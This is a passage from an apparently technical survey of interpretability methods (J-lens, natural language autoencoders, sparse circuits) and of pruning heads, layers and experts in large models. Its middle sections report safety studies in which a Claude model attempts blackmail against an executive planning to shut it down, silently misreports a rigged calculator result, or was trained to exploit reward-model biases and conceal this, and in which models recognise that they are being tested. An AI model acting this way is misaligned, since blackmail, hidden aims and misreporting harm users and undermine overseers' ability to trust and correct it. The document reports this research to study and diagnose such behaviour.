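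Making a model of a given size sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights gives it simpler circuits and better predictions. But sparse models have been hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests developing more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers could explain many of the nonzero weights individually, which they could not do in ordinary models.

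Another approach adds a module of human-readable concepts during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved as training computation grew a thousandfold. The researchers used these trends to predict the loss of an eight-billion-parameter model fairly closely, but could only give bounds for its interpretability measures. The improvement was found in models built to be readable, so it is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

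Modifying an existing model takes less compute than training a new one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave the attention heads of GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo a switch for each pair of tokens. They trained the models to turn off as many switches as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44%, with OLMo's loss rising from 2.25 to about 2.29.

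On the tasks tested, the modified models used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. To copy a sequence of letters, the modified GPT-2 needed nine heads instead of 61. Sparse attention also cut the time needed to identify the heads behind the connections in an attribution graph from several hours to several minutes. But Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts of only 64 tokens and OLMo on texts of 512. Models that have to find information thousands of tokens away may need more connections.

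*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) simplifies the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. It ranks the connections between heads and MLP layers, cuts the least important, and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit gives the same answers as the original model. It keeps a cut only if the model still does the task and predicts other text almost as well as before. Across four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best standard search, and they were smaller in 30 of 32 cases. Repeating the procedure without training the added weights gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the improvement came mainly from changing the model.

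Some of the circuits were small enough for a computer to check every subset of their connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, but one with 400 has far too many to check. Of the 19 circuits that Senthil Kumar checked this way, 11 had no smaller subset that worked.

The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by a median of 9% on new text. The condensed circuit also belongs to the modified model, although on the tested tasks it chose the same answer as the original about 96% of the time. In GPT-2's names task, the method reduced the circuit from 61 heads to 24 but dropped three of the eight known backup heads. Someone who studied only the smaller circuit would therefore miss part of the original model's ability to compensate for damage.

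## Diagnosing a failure from the inside

Researchers chose most of the tasks above because they are simple and easy to repeat, but a failure in a working model may be neither. In August 2025, several Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that early versions of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The symptoms look similar, but the first fault was in the software that ran the models and the second was probably in the training data.

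A sensible order is to reproduce the failure, rule out the serving software as the cause, and then form hypotheses from the model's activations. Researchers can test these hypotheses by intervening on the model, check the surviving explanation on new inputs, and then confirm that a fix works.

### Reproducing the failure and checking the server

To reproduce a failure, a researcher needs the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, along with the model version and the settings for choosing tokens. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may fail only sometimes. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ runs is:

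$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 0.8%, it takes about 373 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The first of Anthropic's three bugs initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could see repeated failures while another saw none. A calculation that assumes the runs are independent would therefore have been misleading. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests then made the problem worse, and in the worst hour the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

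The Thai and Chinese characters came from a second bug, in which a speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. The third bug was in the fast, approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens after the model had computed its probabilities. For some batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong tokens. A recording of the model's activations would probably have looked normal, since the fault came after the last layer. The bug's behaviour also changed with unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

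One good check is to run the same weights and prompt on a second implementation. For example, the approximate method worked correctly on CPUs, which suggested a fault in the software for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic's usual benchmarks had not detected the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### Reading words from an activation

Once researchers have ruled out the server, they need ideas about what went wrong inside the model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) define it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the notation used here:

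$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial x_j^{\,\text{final}}}{\partial x_i^{\,l}} \text{ over } j \ge i, \qquad \text{lens}(x_i^{\,l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,x_i^{\,l})\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $i$ would affect the final stream at position $j$. The researchers average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer, rescale the result and apply the unembedding, $W_U$. On a single prompt, the derivative would also reflect how that text uses a concept. Averaging leaves the model's general tendency to put the concept into words.

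For the prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers checked this by replacing each intermediate value with another, using directions they had found without the lens. The replacements changed the answer at about the layers where the lens had shown each value.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as though every layer represented words the same way. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the J-lens on six kinds of prompt where they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The J-lens found the concept more reliably on all six, although its advantage was small on two. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much on multi-step questions.

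The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions into text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers make no sense. The part of the activity it describes accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the concept.

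Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. Nanda expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens failed to help with any given investigation, but thinks essentially no existing interpretability technique meets that standard of reliability.

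Nanda and two colleagues also tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in their experiments or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, changing the final answer always worked better than changing the intermediate fact, so those results were weak evidence that the lens had found an intermediate step.

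### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences instead of a list of words. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise the error:

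$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbalizer}(x)) \rVert^2$$

This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. So the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, and penalise the verbalizer if it later drifts too far from that starting point. After this first stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs explain 60% to 80%.

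Those percentages do not measure how many statements in a description are correct. NLA descriptions contain false details at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the passage, but they have no direct way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

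The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out. The researchers partly test for this by editing the verbalizer's description. They change a few words, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the results to the original model's residual stream. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description's references from rabbits to mice. The edit produced the new rhyme only about half the time.

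In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction of activity. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and calculation, and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service. Even a convincing explanation of it might apply only to this unusual setup.

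### The Russian replies and the ignored calculator

In one language-switching transcript, a distressed user wrote in English and mentioned drinking vodka late at night, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

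The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each one, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made it unlikely that the NLA was making up these references.

The early references suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language from faint clues. That could happen if someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is better evidence than the descriptions alone, which could show that the model represented Russian but not that this representation caused the reply. To confirm the explanation, the researchers could repair the examples, retrain the model and check that it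 stops switching languages on new prompts.

A second tool, the J-lens, produced different evidence about the timing. Gurnee and colleagues gave it to an AI auditor and asked the auditor to assess 18 claims about six transcripts, including this one. The auditor found no words specific to Russian before "vodka". It scored 6.0 out of 10 on this transcript, compared with 9.9 for an auditor using the NLA. But the answer key came from the earlier NLA study, and the J-lens auditor saw only one layer, so the scores do not show which tool was right. On four of the other transcripts, the two auditors did about equally well.

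In one of those four, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the model had never used the calculator's result, or that it had planned to hide it.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and later drew on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account of the calculation but did not show whether the model intended to deceive. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the final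 answer drew on both the calculator's result and the model's earlier answer, but more strongly on the earlier answer. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a case in which Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one. The lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result came back and "secret" immediately afterwards. The researchers present both words as related to deceptive or norm-violating intent, but attribute "hiding" to a system prompt that described tool calls as private.

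Interventions can also be hard to interpret. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and often wrote that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake" and "fictional". With these removed, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

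Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour, though not the only one. Nanda offers a simpler explanation, that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing the words, and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, but this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

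If a failure appears after finetuning, researchers can look for what changed. OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the two steps of OpenAI's original method. The researchers first selected the sparse autoencoder features whose activations changed most after finetuning, then tested which of them affected the model's answers.

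The second step is necessary because finetuning can change many features that have nothing to do with the failure. OpenAI had trained the dictionary, which had two million features, on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, several of the features whose activation rose most after training on bad advice represented misaligned personas and helped cause the misaligned answers. Several of those whose activation fell most represented helpful assistants and helped cause good answers. Searching only for new, harmful features would have missed the helpful assistant features.

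Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had reported similar early results on Llama and Qwen models in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons, a method that needs no dictionary, using models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Such test models may be unusually easy to diagnose. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that comparing a finetuned model with its base model on random text was enough to reveal what the finetuning was about. They suspect the models had overfitted. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removed the traces. The researchers warn that narrowly finetuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training.

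This warning may also apply to one of the J-lens's most impressive results. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. The lens regularly showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words, even for prompts as unrelated as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Nanda was impressed but noted that this kind of training may make a model represent the subject of the training all the time.

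Researchers can also compare models from different developers by looking for features that exist in only one of them. Anthropic describes a tool that found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. The model it was compared with had no counterpart. The tool does not show whether a developer trained such a behaviour deliberately or it emerged from the data.

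### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns of activity correlated with positive or negative sentiment at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

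The Bonferroni correction deals with the first problem. If a researcher tested all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B at the 5% threshold and none had a real connection to a failure, about 230 would still pass. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head would have to pass at about 0.001%.

The correction does not help with the classifier, because even a random network can carry information from the words in its input. The control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. Suppose a classifier detects a concept with 75% accuracy in the trained model and 68% in the random one, where guessing gives 50%. Training then accounts for 7 of the 25 percentage points above chance. More specific controls can randomise only one block of the network or use a version from early in training.

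A random network cannot reproduce most failures of a large model, so a diagnosis also needs controls that more closely resemble the failure. One is to apply the same readout to similar transcripts in which the model did not fail. If "fake" appears just as often in those, its appearance does not explain the failure. Several of the experiments above included useful controls, such as the counts of other foreign languages and the comparison model without a hidden aim.

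But controls may not help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* connects this problem to redundancy. If two routes through a network can each produce an answer alone, one researcher may find the first and another the second, and both explanations may pass the researchers' tests. To learn which route the model used, they need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, rather than more data of the same kind.

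Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a valid measurement. For example, a classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### What makes large models harder to diagnose

Companies run their largest models for millions of people, so even rare failures affect some users. If a trigger occurs once in 100,000 requests, a researcher who samples requests at random needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. A small model with as many users and the same failure rate would pose the same problem.

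An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer produces five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, so they have to choose which tokens to examine.

The choice of tokens can affect the result. To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests, researchers examined the NLA's descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. On the blackmail test, these descriptions showed signs of recognition less often than the model stated it openly in its text. The open statements took up only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, and the descriptions showed no sign of recognition even at the tokens next to those statements.

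The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the hidden aim, the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, but the output of those trained two-thirds of the way through the layers did not. A larger model usually has more layers to choose from, and its developer may have trained it in several stages, any of which could have introduced the fault.

The J-lens takes less computing power to use. Once a layer's matrix is made, each reading needs only one multiplication by it, followed by the unembedding. Making the matrices takes longer because each prompt needs about as many backward passes as there are numbers in the residual stream, so ten prompts on OPT-66B would need about 92,000 passes. Nanda's group made a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts on eight GPUs, but did not check it thoroughly.

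Few people can fully diagnose a closed model, because outsiders lack the weights and the training data. Even the company's own employees may have limited access. Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from reading many of the conversations that might have helped them find the server bugs.

### Diagnosis from outputs and training data

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a failure without examining activations. OpenAI finds the written reasoning of its current models useful for understanding their behaviour, but warns that this may change. Researchers can also easily ask a model why it acted as it did, but its reply may be dishonest or include inferences it made only afterwards.

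Training data can be more informative if researchers know where to look. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of the data used to finetune Tulu 3, which found that maths prompts in a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features to analyse the texts themselves, so they didn't first have to locate a faulty part of the model.

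Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared these approaches by asking an AI auditor to investigate the model with the hidden aim, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models. Its developers then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

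Some auditors with an NLA succeeded without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. However, the NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford documents.

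When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, it often found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse because they tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages and searched there first, and in that case the NLA helped. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that auditors found, and they could often discover these habits by talking to the model.

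## Finding parts of a model that can be removed

To make a model smaller, engineers look for parts that it works almost as well without. They then prune those parts, which means permanently deleting their weights. Pruning an attention head removes its query, key and value matrices, along with its rows of the output matrix. The experiments above only switched parts off temporarily, so they saved no memory.

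Most methods give every part an importance score and delete the parts with the lowest scores. The direct score compares the model's accuracy with and without the part:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \text{accuracy}(M) - \text{accuracy}(M \text{ without } c)$$

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and 68% without one of its MLP layers, that layer's score is 2 percentage points. A score of zero suggests that the layer can be removed, and a negative score means that the model does better without it.

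Every part needs its own round of testing. To score OPT-66B's 64 MLP layers on 14 tasks, a researcher has to run 896 evaluations, but the 4,608 heads would need 64,512. For the heads, Bansal and colleagues therefore used a gradient estimate:

$$\text{importance}(h) = \text{average of } \left|\, A_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h} \right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the correct answer. This is attribution patching, except that zero replaces the activation from a second prompt. One forward and one backward pass over a task's examples are enough to score every head.

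The score uses an absolute value, so it does not distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. If removing one head would raise the loss by an estimated 0.5 and removing another would lower it by 0.5, both score 0.5. The lowest-ranked heads are therefore those with little effect in either direction. The estimate can also be wrong for the same reasons as attribution patching.

### The OPT-66B study

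Bansal and colleagues used 14 tasks, including exam questions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The prompts contained zero, one or five solved examples. For each task, the researchers removed the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, measured accuracy again, and continued in steps of 10%.

Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the attention heads were gone. On two tasks, accuracy without solved examples was higher at that point than in the full model. Accuracy fell sooner when MLP layers were removed, starting after about 20% of them were gone if the prompt had no solved examples and after about 10% if it had some. The most important heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the most important MLP layers were mostly in the second half of the model.

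The researchers ranked the heads separately for each task and removed a different set each time, so the 70% figure does not describe a single smaller model. The top 30% of heads for one reading task did include 71% of the top 30% for one reasoning task and 76% for another, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But when the researchers removed heads by the reading task's ranking, accuracy on the two reasoning tasks held up only until half the heads were gone, and was much lower with 70% gone.

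For the combined test, the researchers averaged the scores over all the tasks, so this result applies to a single model. With no solved examples, removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers together reduced average accuracy by 5 points. With five, removing 60% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers reduced it by 4 points.

The heads hold 21.7 billion parameters and the MLP layers 43.4 billion, so the first of these combinations removes:

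$$0.7 \times 21.7 + 0.2 \times 43.4 \approx 15.2 + 8.7 = 23.9 \text{ billion parameters}$$

The removed heads and MLP layers hold about 36% of the model's parameters. The heads account for only 23 percentage points of that, although 70% of them are gone. Bansal and colleagues report that the removed heads hold 15.7 billion parameters, which would be 72% of the heads' parameters rather than 70%, and they do not explain the difference. They report 8.5 billion for the removed MLP layers. Their figures add up to 24.2 billion, or 37% of the model, so the discrepancy barely changes the total.

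A better method might have removed more. The researchers scored each part only once, in the complete model, so they may have deleted backup heads that the model needed for self-repair once other heads were gone. They acknowledge that their method was simple and not designed to find the smallest working model.

### Whether the spare capacity came from too little training

Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models such as OPT-66B may be undertrained, meaning that they could learn more than their training taught them. Other research from 2022 also indicated that developers were training large models on too little text. If this explanation is right, the share of removable heads should shrink as training continues. Testing this would require pruning the same model at several stages of training, but the study covered only one finished model.

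Developers now train on far more text. Ling-mini, one of the models in the study of very large activations, had been trained on 20 trillion tokens by the end of the period measured. Engineers can still delete half the experts from some recent mixture-of-experts models with little loss on certain tasks, so longer training has not removed all spare capacity. But this is weak evidence about attention heads, because designers give these models many more experts than any one token uses.

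The 14 tasks may also explain the result, because even a well-trained model may not need most of its heads to choose between a few given answers. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many heads an engineer could delete from a current model.

Deleting a head also saves less memory in models with grouped-query attention, because each group of heads shares key and value weights, which have to stay until every head in the group is deleted.

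### Removing whole layers

A layer of OPT-66B holds about a billion parameters, so deleting one saves memory and makes the model faster. The model can still run because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If an engineer deletes layer 10, layer 11 receives the stream as it was after layer 9.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of removing one layer at a time from Llama and Qwen models. A few layers were nearly redundant, including some early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. But removing certain other layers sharply reduced performance on school mathematics and programming problems. News summaries were largely unaffected, and performance on classification tasks also holds up fairly well when layers are removed.

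Which layers seem important depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that early layers contributed most when researchers measured the likelihood the model assigned to given text or how well it retrieved information, but that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and writing text. An engineer who measured only likelihood could therefore delete deep layers that the model needs to solve a problem.

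### How REAP scores an expert

Mixture-of-experts models could benefit most from pruning, because nearly all their weights are in the experts. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, 116 billion of them in experts. Removing half the experts would reduce its memory use from about 240 GB to 125 GB. The computation per token would stay about the same, because the router would still choose eight experts for each token.

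The simplest method runs the model on a sample of text, called calibration data, and deletes the experts that the router chooses least often. This can remove a specialist that is rarely used but matters a great deal when it is. REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REAP the Experts*, measures how much an expert contributes each time the router chooses it:

$$S_j = \text{average of } g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert \text{ over the tokens sent to expert } j$$

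The router gives the expert's output $f_j(x)$ a weight $g_j(x)$, and $\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ is the length of that output. Suppose expert A handles 1,000 tokens, each with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2, while expert B handles only ten, each with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 6. A method that ranks experts by token count would remove B first, but REAP scores A at 0.2 and B at 3, so it removes A first.

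When an expert is removed, the router sends its tokens to the next-best expert, so the layer loses one output and gains another. REAP ignores the replacement because it varies from token to token. This is reasonable if the removed expert had a small weight, since the replacement's weight cannot be large either.

Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, and on Kimi K2, with a trillion. They used calibration data that included code and examples of tool use, and did not retrain the models afterwards. The scores below are percentages:

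| Model | Experts removed | Writing code | Fixing real software | Using tools | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | None | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 77.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |

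Kimi K2 wrote code almost as well after losing half its experts, but its multiple-choice score fell by nearly 14 points and its score on multi-turn tool-use tasks fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. The small gains on some coding tests may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each large model with only one random seed.

The choice of ranking method mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead used token counts to choose which half of Kimi K2's experts to remove, the model's code-writing score fell to 5.6%. A poor ranking method can therefore make a model seem to have no spare capacity.

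Some earlier studies had found that merging similar experts worked better than deleting them. Lasby and colleagues explain that the router mixes two experts in different proportions for each token, and merging them fixes those proportions. After removing half the experts from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they measured an average coding score of 54.1% when pruning with REAP and 36.4% with one merging method, compared with 55.8% for the full model. The merged model did better than the pruned one on multiple-choice questions. The earlier studies had relied on such questions and on how well the models predicted text.

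### The effect of the calibration data

REAP can fail if the calibration data does not match the intended use. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated it on general web text, several of the compressed models could no longer write any correct code.

In Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, one formula covers most of the common scores:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{x} g_j(x)^{\alpha}\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert^{\beta}$$

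The sum runs over the $N_j$ tokens sent to expert $j$. The score is the token count when all three exponents are 0, and REAP when they are all 1. When $b$ and $\beta$ are 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, the score is the average length of the expert's output, without the router's weight.

This last version worked best with general text. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from a Qwen3 model that had scored 87.1% on a programming test. Its score fell to 86.8% with the average-length version, 59.9% with REAP and zero with the token count. They found that the router's choices and weights depend heavily on the type of text, while the length of an expert's output is more stable. When the engineer knew what the model was for and had matching text, scores that included the router's choices and weights often did best, although no score was best for every model.

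Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, for use in programming. Removing half the experts from either model caused no statistically detectable loss on the main coding test. Almost all the damage was to other abilities, which Jha considers the intended trade-off. These experts were therefore removable from a model that would be used only for coding.

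### Choosing experts as a group

Two experts may each be dispensable while the other is present. Scores for individual experts miss this, so several methods from 2026 jointly choose which experts to remove.

Tseng and colleagues developed HOPE, which adds a score for each pair. Suppose two experts contribute outputs of length 2 and 3 to the same token. Taken separately, their squared contributions are 4 and 9, which add up to 13. If both outputs point in the same direction, removing both experts takes away a contribution of length 5, whose square is 25. HOPE includes the extra 12 as the pair's interaction, and then looks for the set of experts with the lowest total:

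$$\min_{P}\; \sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in P} F_{ij}, \qquad F_{ij} = \text{average of } g_i\lVert f_i\rVert\; g_j\lVert f_j\rVert \text{ over tokens that use both}$$

$P$ is the set of experts to remove. With only the single-expert terms, HOPE chooses the same experts as REAP. In one model, the interaction terms were on average a third as large as the single-expert terms. HOPE had its largest advantage over REAP when removing 40% to 50% of the experts. At those rates it scored higher in every test on difficult software tasks, by 2.8 points on average. But HOPE uses only the lengths of the experts' output vectors, so it assumes the worst case, in which they all point the same way. Two outputs that point in opposite directions would partly cancel, so removing both experts might do little harm.

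OptEP avoids this assumption by comparing the layer's output before and after pruning. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. There are about 10³⁰ ways to keep 32 experts out of 128, too many to try, so OptEP gives each expert an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to find the strengths that best reproduce the original output. It keeps the experts with the highest strengths and can then adjust their weights to make up for the removed ones.

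Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used a method called OptEP to remove three quarters of the experts from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and then adjusted the rest. The smaller model scored 94.7% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.6% for the full model. It scored 91.9% without the adjustment, and a model cut to the same number of experts with another method, REAP, scored 84.1%. The researchers chose experts separately for a second model specialised in coding. It kept 48 experts per layer instead of 32, but its score on coding still fell from 66.7% to 56.2%. The removed experts were not necessarily unused in the full model, because the adjustment may have let the remaining ones take over part of their function.

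Mixtral, an older model with only eight experts per layer, had much less redundant capacity. Removing two of the eight reduced its mathematics score from 47.6% to 25.3% before adjustment and 32.9% after. Each expert probably does a larger share of the work when there are so few, so a compression rate that works for one mixture-of-experts model may severely damage another.

In *DPMA*, Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to choose what to do with each expert. It can delete the expert outright, merge its weights into others, or delete the weights and redirect its tokens to a remaining expert. It can also keep more experts in some layers than in others. When it removed half the experts, it deleted 86% of the removed ones outright in a Qwen3 model but only 8% in OLMoE, a smaller model where it mostly redirected tokens. Even with these options, removing three quarters of the experts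 reduced the Qwen3 model's average on multiple-choice tests from 72.0% to 51.5%, where guessing would give about 34%. Irureta and colleagues calibrated with general web text, which may partly explain why the loss was so much larger than OptEP's on mathematics.

### Parts that cannot be removed

Some very small parts are indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found a few experts that were almost as critical. The table compares each removal with a control, which was removing 7,000 other large weights from Llama-7B or random experts from the two mixture-of-experts models.

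| Model | Removed | Average score before | After | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 weight | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 experts | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The scores come from different sets of tests, so they can only be compared within a row. DeepSeek-R1's tests required long reasoning and programming, which may be why its score fell so far.

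The critical weight, called a super weight, is in an early MLP layer of Llama-7B. It helps create one of the massive activations described above. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects. Without it, the model gives too much probability to very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the full model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model ranks "the" above "cold".

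Super experts have a similar role. In the Qwen3 model, one expert in each of three consecutive early layers builds up the massive activations. Su and colleagues found that removing all three eliminated these activations and made the attention sinks collapse. The same experts were critical whatever text the researchers used, and post-training did not change which ones they were.

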